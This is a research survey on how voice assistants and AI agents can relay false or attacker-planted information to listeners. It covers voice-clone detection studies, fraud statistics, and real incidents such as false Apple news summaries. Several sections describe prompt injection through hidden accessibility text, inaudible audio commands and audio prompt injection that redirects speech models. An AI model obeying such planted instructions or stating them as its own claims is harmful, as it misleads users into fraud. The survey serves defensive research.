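| Offer that doesn't suit the recipient | Audible | Present if the model considers it important |

The clues most likely to survive are those about what the message asks for. They seem to have helped the Pakistani participants recognize the fake account alert, a type of scam that some already knew. These clues did not prevent the payment to the boss, where the request seemed normal for the role and the name seemed trustworthy.

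A model could also help with errors that people cannot hear. Because it receives the text as written, it could in principle detect that a firm's name is misspelled and alert the listener. GuardLens helped people in a similar way, by giving them information they would otherwise have had to look for. But this only works if the assistant mentions the problem, and one of the two models in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests often did not.

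### When the speech and the screen disagree

A screen reader usually works from accessibility data rather than the picture on the screen. This data is a structured description of a page or app that includes its text, buttons, headings and image labels. Developers can make the description differ from what they display by adding hidden content or leaving out visible content, so a blind user and a sighted user with the same email open may get different information.

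Sharevski and Zeidieh found that several participants' screen readers announced "phishing" before reading the sender and subject, although the word did not appear in the visible warning. This was meant to help, but it didn't help them much because they weren't expecting it and were waiting for the sender's name.

In other cases, screen reader users get less information than sighted users. Khan and colleagues found that participants had to download an image and run it through separate text-recognition software to read any text inside it, which meant saving a file from an unknown sender before they could read it. One participant often gave up some privacy by asking friends to describe images instead.

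Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2025), in *Broken Access*, looked for mismatches of this kind in account logins. They ran six screen readers through common login methods, such as one-time codes and security keys, then had software transcribe the speech and compare it with the original text. The similarity score was between 75% and 90% for a news article, but for login instructions it was below 50% in 22 of 33 combinations of screen reader and login method.

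Some screen readers could not read a one-time code at all, and others read "1234" as "one thousand two hundred thirty-four". The scores count unimportant text such as slogans as well as instructions, and Akanda and colleagues warn that a higher score does not necessarily mean better communication.

They also compared the real names of two banks with versions that differed by one letter, and the transcripts were identical. This agrees with what happened to people in the GuardLens study, but it is weaker evidence because speech recognition software tends to produce familiar words and could have missed a difference that a person would hear. No blind people took part in the tests.

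In another test, false information covered the genuine text on the screen. Three of the four desktop screen readers read the false information aloud, while the fourth, NVDA, read the genuine text underneath. In this case, hearing something different from what a sighted person saw would have protected an NVDA user.

AI agents that operate phones now use the same accessibility data. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) studied two systems that open apps and carry out tasks on Android by reading this data, which takes less computation and is more reliable than interpreting screenshots. They planted instructions in places such as notifications, web pages and contact details, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent left its task to find and report a harmless detail about the phone.

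Across all the places tested, the success rate ranged from 15% to 82%, depending on the system and the model running it. Each setting had only five trials, so the individual figures are rough. Adding screenshots to one system's input lowered the success rate by 7 to 27 percentage points in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the fourth.

In one test, the planted text was in the accessibility data but not on the visible screen. With the more vulnerable system, the attack worked in 95% of trials with one model and 65% with the other. An instruction in an ordinary, visible note worked in 90% of trials with both. Hiding the text did not clearly make the attack more effective, but it prevented a sighted owner from seeing what the agent had read.

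A voice assistant that summarizes the screen from accessibility data could have the same problem and read out a claim that is not visible on the screen. Deivasigamani and colleagues did not test this. They counted an agent as unaffected if it only repeated planted text, but the repetition itself could harm someone listening to a summary.

They recommend that agents record which app each piece of text came from, which part of the interface held it and whether the user could see it, but they have not tested how well this works. The record of visibility could be especially useful to a blind user, because a screen reader may speak hidden text in the same voice as everything else, and the user cannot check it against the screen.

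## Voice phishing experiments and fraud reports

Phone fraud also deceives people through speech, and researchers have studied it far more than false spoken summaries. In voice phishing, a caller or the sender of a voice message poses as someone the target trusts. Recent experiments focus on voice clones, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

Experiments on voice clones apply only partly to voice assistants. A scammer can use a clone to sound like the listener's manager, but in SafeBreach's demonstration, Gemini used its own voice to announce a false message attributed to the manager.

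### What carries over from phone calls

Words convey most of a demand's authority and urgency, so an assistant can relay a boss's demand for immediate payment much as a caller would make it. A summary might even leave out threats or flattery that would make a listener suspicious.

A voice assistant puts less real-time pressure on the user than a scam caller does. A live caller can answer objections and keep the victim on the line. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls despite saying they were suspicious. An assistant that waits for a spoken reply also encourages a quick answer, but the user can ignore it without hanging up on anyone.

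Judging a message by the sound of the voice doesn't carry over to assistants, because an assistant's voice is openly synthetic and sounds the same whether the message is genuine or false. Software that detects synthetic speech wouldn't help either, since it would flag every answer.

A cloned voice can also persuade in ways an assistant cannot. Hearing what seems to be a sister crying on the phone may move someone more than hearing an assistant say she needs money. Experiments with clones could therefore overstate how often people would act on a false spoken summary, even though clones give listeners more chances to notice the deception.

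### How well people recognize synthetic voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested 604 people online for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024; final version 2025). They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each.

In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't mention that some voices were synthetic. When a pair combined a real voice with its clone, the median participant answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two clips of one real speaker and 11% for two real people with similar voices, so participants weren't calling every pair the same.

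In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing.

The listeners had never met the speakers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. Someone who knows the speaker's voice well may be harder to fool, particularly in a long conversation. People judged longer clips more accurately than shorter ones, and unscripted speech more accurately than sentences read aloud. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. A follow-up with 30 people showed a similar pattern but could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity.

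This advice would work differently with an assistant, because a user who asks "what else did she say?" gets another answer in the same voice, possibly from the same altered message. Asking to hear the message verbatim would help more, and calling the person would be better still.

A larger study found similar accuracy for the newest synthetic voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game. They heard a clip, called it real or fake and then learned the answer. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players recognized 71.2% of all fakes but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a scammer to get.

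The game repeated a 2021 study in which players recognized 72.9% of fakes and 72.7% of real clips. In the new study, accuracy on real clips fell to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but are no worse at hearing signs of synthesis.

Their own figures suggest that telling the two apart also became harder. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes too. A standard measure separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to be suspicious:

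d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here *H* is the share of fakes that people call fake, *F* is the share of real clips they call fake, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses at random scores zero, no matter how suspicious they are. Players scored about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in the new study. With their 2021 ability and their new level of suspicion, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes.

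The clips themselves may account for some of the change, because two of the three collections that supplied the real ones date from after 2021. The players also chose to take part in a game about spotting fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than someone answering the phone.

Accuracy was lowest in the smallest of these experiments, in which Bhatti and colleagues asked 22 people to judge 16 short clips from scam calls, half with human speakers and half with generic synthetic voices. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although the paper also reports a *d′* near zero, which would normally mean an accuracy of about 50%. The clips used only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so one unusually stiff human reader could have lowered the score considerably.

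| Study | Listeners | What they judged | Result for synthetic speech | Result for real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Single clips, half of them clones | 60.8% recognized | 67.4% recognized |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Single clips from 138 systems | 71.2% recognized | 64.1% recognized |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Scam-call clips with generic voices | Most listeners called 6 of 8 clips human | Most listeners called 5 of 8 clips AI |

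*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, many of which found that people detect voice deepfakes with 60% to 80% accuracy. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people cannot reliably detect synthetic speech without help.

Participants in these studies say they listen for breathing, pauses, accent, inflection and emotion, but such clues can mislead. People in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues mentioned background noise 79 times, although the noise level had no significant effect on their accuracy.

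### When a label vouches for the source

One recent experiment tested something closer to an assistant's announcement. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to act as social media moderators and mark any part of a recording that sounded synthetic. Each person heard 20 clips: five real, five synthetic and ten that mixed the two. The researchers labelled a random half of the clips as originating "from a verified source", whether or not this was true.

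The label had no significant effect on detection. Participants marked about three percentage points less of the synthetic speech when they saw the label, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about seven points to a rise of about one. They spent an average of 32 seconds less on labeled clips. This could mean that the label made them listen less carefully, but Erscoi and Kinnunen do not report a significance test for the difference in time.

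Detection was also too low for a label to reduce it much. Participants marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips. As a group, they marked parts of all five clips but never marked more than 70% of one, the threshold for identifying it as fully synthetic. People had noticed something wrong but underestimated how much of each clip was fake.

The label is an imperfect stand-in for an assistant that announces a sender. It was text, it presented a recording as trustworthy, and it came from a fictional platform that participants had never used. Participants were also looking for fakes. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for years and isn't expecting a false message might give its announcement much more weight. The experiment gives no reason to assume this, but it can't rule it out.

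### Blind and low-vision listeners

Inclusive Security, a research group at DePaul University in Chicago, says in a summary of its study of blind and low-vision people that audio deepfakes are hard to spot regardless of experience with synthetic voices. One might have expected people who use screen readers to recognize synthetic speech better than others, since they hear it all day.

*Uncovering Human Traits in Determining Real and Spoofed Audio* (2024), by a different team, reports that blind and sighted people distinguished real from spoofed audio with similar accuracy, although each group had its own strengths. Both groups listened for accents, breathing, inflection and emotion, and both found the task mentally demanding.

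The blind participants who caught phishing emails by ear did so mainly by noticing errors in the text, and a voice clone may have no such errors.

### When a speech model changes its voice

An assistant that generates speech directly could both clone a voice and make announcements in it. GPT-4o is a model of this kind. In its system card, a safety report published in August 2024, OpenAI reported that in rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally produced speech that resembled the user's own voice. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a separate program to detect departures from them.

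The user's voice was copied by accident in testing, and copying it would be a poor way to impersonate the user's manager. The accident is still relevant because a text-first system avoids this kind of error. The developer selects the voice separately, so an error in the written answer cannot change who seems to be speaking.

### What people say they would do

Someone who correctly thinks that a caller is an AI system may still believe it is calling from the bank and do what it asks. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2026) measured willingness to comply among 4,100 US adults. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, and most of the calls were scams.

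The five scams were a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a call from the police involving a grandmother, and a sister in distress. Across all five, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The highest figure, 36.1%, was for the sister, whose voice was cloned.

This doesn't show that cloning made the difference. A donation appeal in a human voice, from a caller the participant didn't know, reached 32.6%. The sister's call also combined a cloned voice with an emotional story and a family tie. Thousands of strangers took part, so the clone cannot have sounded like each participant's sister. Participants had to imagine the relationship, much as the Pakistani participants in the email study had to imagine a boss.

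*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary of the study on LessWrong, reports that the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else they measured, whether participants thought the voice was human or AI. If so, a false message could be effective without a convincing human voice, as when an assistant delivers it. But participants rated persuasiveness and answered the question about complying in the same survey. Someone already inclined to say yes would naturally call the caller persuasive, so the link may be weaker evidence of causation than it appears.

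Participants identified 70.3% of the AI callers, but they also mistook most human callers for AI, recognizing them as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the condition. The 70.3% figure alone is therefore weak evidence that participants could tell the two apart. The summary also gives detection rates of just over 50% for AI voices when participants are grouped by how often they use AI, and it doesn't explain why these rates are lower than 70.3%.

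Answering "unsure" in a survey is very different from sending money. On a real call, people might comply less because they would hesitate to risk their own savings, or more because they are frightened and a live caller is urging them on. The 16.5% figure is therefore a poor predictor of compliance on actual calls, and it is even less reliable for spoken summaries.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what such calls would earn. A human caller on US wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the AI models would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at roughly $62 an hour. At its estimated profit, the most profitable model would have to make calls around the clock for 226 days to recover that cost.

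These margins are thin and depend on the survey's estimates of compliance. They are relevant to assistants mainly because an attacker who sends a text message doesn't pay for a voice model or a phone call, since the victim's own assistant supplies the speech. The same attack could then be worthwhile at a much lower rate of compliance, if it gets past the assistant's defenses.

### Spoken warnings during scam calls

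If people can't judge a caller by the voice, a spoken warning might help. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues tested such warnings on 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025.

The researchers called participants without telling them in advance, then explained the study and asked for their consent. A recorded scam message offered a lower interest rate or claimed there was a problem with the participant's social security number, and told the participant to press one. Some participants heard only the scam, while others first heard either a short warning or a contextual warning describing the kind of scam that would follow.

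Only two of the 72 people pressed 1. Both were blind, and both had heard the contextual warning before the social security message. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) reports that one had trouble with a screen reader, while the other believed the warning and pressed 1 hoping to waste the scammer's time.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that warnings reduce compliance, because none of the 24 people who heard no warning pressed 1 either. The true compliance rate without a warning could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. If that rate were 5% and a warning halved it, researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

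The choice of scams may explain the result, since Americans have heard many robocalls about interest rates and Social Security numbers. A message pretending to come from a manager the person knows would be less familiar. A larger share of people might act on it, which would also make a warning's effect easier to measure.

In interviews afterwards, blind and sighted participants both considered the contextual warnings a strong cue. They wanted phone companies to combine these warnings with labels such as "Scam Likely", which US carriers show on the screen when a call looks suspicious. Participants also recommended ways to improve accessibility. The researchers discussed privacy, since a system may have to analyze a call before it can describe the scam.

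Unlike the Gmail warnings that screen reader users skipped, these warnings played before the scam on the same audio channel, so listeners did not have to find them. An assistant could likewise mention that a number is unsaved before it gives the message. But a listener can understand a warning and still do what it was meant to prevent, as did the person who pressed one to annoy the scammer.

### Fraud reports

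Impersonation is a large problem, whatever technology the criminals use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Almost one in three fraud reports involved an imposter.

About a million people reported such scams, according to Quartz (2026), and roughly four in five of them lost nothing. The median loss among the rest was $700. Dividing total losses by about 200,000 victims gives an average of $17,500, so a small number of people must have lost very large sums.

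Many of the most costly scams began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuaded people to move their money to "protect" it. The alerts came by phone, text and email. An assistant could repeat such an alert as if it were the assistant's own warning, but the fraud figures don't show how often this happens.

The FBI collects separate reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3. IC3's report for 2025 is the first with a section on AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. Losses from these complaints were more than $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

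Scams using cloned voices of relatives in trouble accounted for very little of that money, although voice clones feature prominently in warnings about AI fraud. PPC Land puts the losses from these distress scams at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The FBI says the AI figures could be too low, as iTnews also reports. A victim can mention AI only if they suspect it, and the detection experiments show how unreliable such suspicions are. Suppose every victim of a phone scam had to say whether the caller's voice was synthetic, and did as well as the participants tested by Barrington and colleagues. If a share *p* of the calls used synthetic voices, the share of victims who reported one would be

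0.608p + 0.326(1 − p)

If no calls used synthetic voices, 33% of victims would still report one, and if half the calls did, 47% would. A large change in what criminals do would therefore cause a fairly small change in the reports. Real complaints are even less informative, because nobody makes victims consider whether the voice was synthetic, and many of the scams never involve a voice.

Complaint data also omit people who never report a crime and include some who misunderstand what happened to them. The data are more useful for showing which of the stories criminals tell lead people to lose money. IC3 lists $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, and $797.9 million from government impersonation. People over 60 reported about $7.7 billion in losses across all types of crime, up 37% from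 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FTC and FBI totals can overlap because a victim may report the same fraud to both.

None of the published categories covers voice assistants. If an employee heard an assistant read out a false payment request in the car and sent the money, the complaint would probably say that someone had impersonated a supplier. The employee might not mention the assistant, or know that its summary differed from the original message. The billions lost to other impersonators are therefore not evidence of fraud through voice assistants, but the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against it.

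## Experiments with sound that machines and people hear differently

In a voice phishing call, the victim and any machine listening in would hear the same words. Security researchers have also built audio adversarial examples, sounds that a machine interprets differently from a human listener. Let *M(x)* be the message a machine takes from a sound *x*, and *H(x)* the message a person takes from it. The sound is adversarial if

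M(x) = t and H(x) ≠ t

where *t* is a message the attacker chose. The person may hear nothing, a burst of noise or an ordinary song.

These experiments show that a person and a machine can get different messages from the same sound, so even a user who was in the room can't be sure what the assistant received. But most of this work attacks the assistant's audio input. The main risk with spoken summaries is that the assistant reads untrusted text and then gives a false answer, which the listener hears clearly.

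### From hidden commands to hidden instructions

The first experiments targeted speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) cites a 2015 paper on the gap between human and machine speech recognition and the 2016 paper *Hidden Voice Commands*.

*DolphinAttack* (2017) tested commands at frequencies too high for people to hear. The commands worked on seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, across 16 platforms. They started FaceTime calls on iPhones, played music on an Amazon Echo and interfered with the navigation system of an Audi. The attack worked from up to about 175 centimeters away, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). According to a GCVE record (2023), two later generations of Echo Dot had a similar weakness,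 accepting a substantial fraction of commands at pitches many adults can't hear.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text program, transcribed them as other sentences. They could also make it transcribe music as speech, or transcribe nothing while someone was talking. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella point out in *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022) that this attack required knowledge of the program's internals and did not work when a loudspeaker played the sound across a room.

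In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classification model without knowing its architecture or parameters. The model gave the answer they wanted 87% of the time, and the added noise left listeners' perception unchanged in 89% of cases. However, forcing a model to give a chosen label is easier than forcing it to transcribe a chosen sentence. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote that people could easily hear the changes in existing attacks on speech recognition. Their own changes were effectively inaudible to people and still produced the chosen sentence every time. They made less progress on playing the sounds aloud, which they tested only in simulated surroundings.

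*BarrierBypass* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Abdullah and colleagues that many hidden commands would not work in real settings because they were inaccurate and rarely transferred between systems. *BarrierBypass* instead used plain speech, playing commands through a loudspeaker on the other side of a physical barrier.

Newer models process sound and text together, so a sound can carry an instruction to the language model itself. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh, Nassi and Shmatikov demonstrated this in 2023. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in that demonstration, a sound planted an instruction in the model's own output, which then influenced the rest of the conversation. The 2023 study consisted of case studies on two models, and people could hear the changes to the sound.

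### Recordings that mislead a speech model

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. Their scenario is the audio counterpart of an injection in a written message. A user asks an assistant about a recording from someone else, such as a meeting to transcribe or a piece of music to identify. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask.

The experiments covered ten target responses on 13 models, with 100 new user requests for each combination. The target responses included false statements, fraudulent links and refusals to help. Three language models judged whether each answer showed the intended behavior. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 94% across five kinds of misbehavior, although one model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to mislead. Two others sometimes corrected the false information after stating it.

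The attack required access to the model's architecture and parameters, which developers publish for many speech models but not for most leading assistants. Chen and colleagues therefore took sounds that had worked on public models and tried them on three related commercial systems from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The false-statement attacks succeeded 83%, 55% and 37% of the time. New sounds would succeed somewhat less often, because these had all worked once already.

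The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is weaker than the paper's title suggests. No human listeners took part, and the sound-quality scores compare the altered recordings with processed versions, not with the originals. The researchers scored the models' text output and did not test phones or smart speakers.

A recording can mislead a model without any hidden sound. In an example from *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), a speaker asks whether a car horn just sounded. The recording contains no horn, but a model described a loud, piercing one and, when asked, said it lasted from second 8 to second 12. False premises of this kind succeeded far more often in speech than in writing. For one set of misleading sounds, the success rate rose from 16% in writing to 67% in speech for Audio Flamingo 3, and from 28% to 95% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

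The car horn recording isn't an audio adversarial example by the definition above, because a person would hear the same question as the machine. It is closer to the main problem with spoken summaries, where the assistant states someone else's claim as its own. The experiment was about background sounds, so a false claim about a delivery or a payment might work more or less often.

*Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes recordings altered to make speech models keep talking until they reach their length limit. This would annoy a driver and waste computing power, but it isn't meant to make an answer false.

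### Instructions laid over the user's voice

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studied an attacker who plays a sound while the user is talking to an assistant. The attacker can't see inside the model or control what the user says. Some of the sounds were inaudible, some resembled noise, and some were audible speech that the user might not follow, such as speech in a foreign language.

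The researchers tested 11 models on tasks from eight areas of daily life, including smart home control and managing money, and gave them simulated versions of more than 50 tools. In the main test, they gave the models recordings that combined a user's request with an attacker's instruction. They used another language model to help judge whether each model had followed the attacker's instruction, completed the user's request, or both.

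| Model | User's request completed, no attack | User's request completed, under attack | Attacker's instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 41.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 10.1% | 27.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 76.0% | 25.2% | 49.4% |

The average combines methods with very different success rates. Inaudible commands of the kind tested in 2017 succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 6% for whispered commands.

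Gemini 3 Pro's last two figures add up to more than 100%. If the judging was right, the model did both what the user wanted and what the attacker wanted in at least a tenth of the trials. Those cases would be the hardest for users to notice, because they would still get the answer they expected.

Liu and colleagues suggest that better hearing makes a model easier to attack. Across the 11 models, the correlation between completing ordinary requests and following the attacker is about 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite, which failed at most requests even when nobody interfered. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash was the best at ordinary requests and less vulnerable than average, so a capable model isn't necessarily easy to attack.

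The researchers also played sounds to real devices. At half a meter, the average success rate was 69% when the source faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Success also generally fell with distance, although some foreign-language commands still worked at five meters.

Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory used a Doubao AI smartphone while the team injected commands. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and participants rarely noticed them. Participants were more likely to notice commands spoken in a dialect or a foreign language, but often didn't understand them. To send the inaudible commands, an attacker would have to bring an amplifier and a special loudspeaker close to the victim.

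Liu and colleagues caution that a simulated tool call shows whether a model followed the wrong instruction, but doesn't prove that every real product would carry out the same risky action, since a bank's app might ask for a password first. They also warn that the judging model may be biased and that their physical tests covered only selected devices and rooms. They reported their findings to several teams, including those behind Doubao and Qwen, but do not claim that any company confirmed or fixed the problem.

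The study measured what the models did with their tools, so it provides little evidence about false spoken answers. The drop in completed requests is still informative because a user who asks for the weather and doesn't get it has reason to suspect that something went wrong. A tampered message summary is harder to notice because it seems to answer the question.

### When a device obeys its own speaker

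An assistant's speech can also become its input. Esposito and colleagues found that an Amazon Echo would obey commands in recordings it was playing itself. An attacker could play such a recording on the device by pairing a phone with it over Bluetooth, which required being nearby for a short time, or remotely by tricking the user into opening a malicious radio skill.

Using a second flaw that kept the recording at full volume, the researchers switched lights in 14 of 15 attempts, placed phone calls in 11 of 15 and made purchases in all five attempts. They used their own accounts and mainly tested a third-generation Echo Dot. They also cite earlier research in which Android phones gave spoken commands to themselves and to nearby devices.

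The main obstacle was that people could hear the commands. In a trial in three households, everyone in the same room heard them, but nobody two rooms away could make them out. Hidden sounds did not solve this problem, because at best 2% of the short clips made the Echo carry out a complete command, and the successful tracks worked again only about 15% of the time.

In the household trial, the researchers left an impostor skill running, and it intercepted all 41 requests that the participants made. Everyone noticed slow replies and wrong answers, but they blamed a bug, and several said that Alexa often gave them odd replies. Only one person restarted the device, because of a blinking light. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that an assistant's ordinary mistakes can hide an attack.

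Amazon learned of the flaws in January 2021 and rated them medium severity. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the self-command flaw as critical in *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), with a score of 9.8 out of 10.

Amazon's fix seems incomplete. In March 2022, Amazon told Threatpost that it had fixed the remote problem involving skills and long silences, but did not mention Bluetooth. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves* reported that attackers could no longer use skills or radio stations this way. It also said the Bluetooth attack had depended on skills, which doesn't match the researchers' account. In a 2023 thesis, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, Esposito described the flaws as "(partially) fixed by Amazon". The remote route appears closed, but it is unclear whether an attack through a paired phone would still work.

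Other smart speakers may be harder to trigger. HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* describes an informal attempt on Google's devices that only turned some lights on and off.

A spoken summary also comes out of the device's own speaker, but Esposito and colleagues used recordings and did not have Alexa read messages aloud, so their results don't show that a summary could trigger a device.

### Hidden sound compared with plain text

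For someone who listens to message summaries, hidden sound is a much smaller concern than plain text, mostly because the two attacks require different kinds of access, as the table shows.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a message or notification | A way to send it to the user | Possibly nothing, since the assistant gives a normal answer |
| Altered recording | A user who asks about the recording, and access to the model or a close relative | Possibly a slight change in the sound |
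| Sound played over the user's speech | A loudspeaker within a few meters at the right moment | Often a missing answer, and sometimes the sound |
| Recording played by the device itself | A paired phone or, before Amazon's fix, a malicious skill | The spoken command, if anyone is near |

The false messages and the audio attacks can't be compared by success rate, because SafeBreach reported no success rate for its messages and the audio studies used different models and definitions of success. But an attacker can send a text to thousands of people from anywhere, while most attacks played through the air reach only one room.

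Hidden sound would matter more if assistants routinely summarized voice messages, because an attacker could then send a recording as easily as a text. Google's feature for shortening messages on Android skips voice messages, but other assistants already accept meeting recordings and videos.

Even then, an attacker might have little reason to hide anything, since someone who asks for a summary of a voice message hasn't listened to it. The example of the nonexistent car horn suggests that a lie in ordinary speech could be enough.

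Concealing the alteration would help an attacker against users who check the original. A user who doubts a summary of a text may hear what is wrong when the original is read aloud. With an altered recording, the same user may hear nothing unusual on playback and conclude that the summary must have come from somewhere else in the message.

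## Records from everyday use

Researchers produced all the altered answers described so far while testing a product or a model. The best-documented failures in everyday use had no known attacker. In each case, someone published text for human readers, and a company's software repeated or reworded it badly.

### Web pages read aloud

In 2017, a BBC reporter asked a Google Home speaker whether Barack Obama was planning a coup. The speaker replied that Obama might be "in bed with the Communist Chinese" and plotting a coup at the end of his term, which was already over. The reporter explained in the BBC's *Google's fake news Snippets* that the words came from a featured snippet, an extract from a web page that Google's software picks automatically to answer a search. Bailiwick Express identified the source as Secrets of the Fed, a conspiracy website.

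Someone who typed the same question got the same snippet, but the first link below it led to an article debunking the claim. The speaker gave only one answer. The false claim came from the web page, since no language model had reworded the text.

The reporter had asked the question on purpose after reading about other bad snippets, and the account includes no reports of harm. Google apologized for any offense and changed this answer and several others the reporter raised.

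In January 2018, people noticed that Google Assistant wouldn't answer "Who is Jesus?" According to Fortune (2018), Google explained that some spoken responses come from the web, where text on certain topics is more vulnerable to vandalism and spam. The company stopped answering questions about religious figures until it could fix the problem. Google therefore knew, years before it put a large language model in its assistant, that strangers could change what its speakers told people.

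In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge. Alexa suggested touching a penny to the exposed prongs of a phone charger plugged halfway into the wall, which can cause violent electric shocks and fires. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reports that the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was with her and that nobody tried it. Amazon said it had quickly fixed the error, but its statement didn't explain how Alexa chose the answer.

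Alexa introduced the challenge as something it had found on the web and gave the site's address. But it left out the article's warning, which reportedly advised against such challenges (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous 'challenge' to child*, 2021). The accurate attribution was little use to a ten-year-old, who is unlikely to know whether to trust a website she has never heard of.

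### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's on-screen notification summaries have contained errors that a spoken summary could also make. In December 2024, an iPhone condensed three BBC News notifications into one line that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione that week as the suspected killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. 9to5Mac pointed out that users could tap the summary to see each original notification.

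According to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*, one later alert declared Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and another falsely announced that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Other publishers had the same problem. Willison (2024) relays an example in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". The Netanyahu and Littler summaries presented possible events as if they had happened, and still read like normal headlines.

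The false alerts carried the BBC's logo because the original notifications had come from the BBC's app. Gemini supplied a false sender in SafeBreach's tests, but here the sender was correct, which gave the BBC's authority to statements it had never made. A voice assistant could make the same mistake if ordinary software announced the sender and a model summarized the message.

The published complaints concern misinformation and damage to the BBC's reputation, and they don't identify anyone who acted on a false alert. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). In January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that the test version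 of iOS 18.3 put the remaining summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

News summaries returned to test versions of iOS 26 in July 2025. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), Apple said it had improved them, let users choose which categories of app to summarize, and marked news summaries with italics and a label naming Apple Intelligence. AppleInsider found that the news option had a red warning beside it that summarizing "may change the meaning of the original headlines", but the options for messages and other apps did not. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that the feature stayed in the finished software.

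Listeners can't see italics or red text, so Apple would need a spoken equivalent if Siri read these summaries aloud. Apple's changes also followed public complaints. It suspended summaries of news, which large publishers had objected to, but left summaries of personal messages running. People whose phones misreport a friend's text lack a large publisher's means of drawing public attention to the error.

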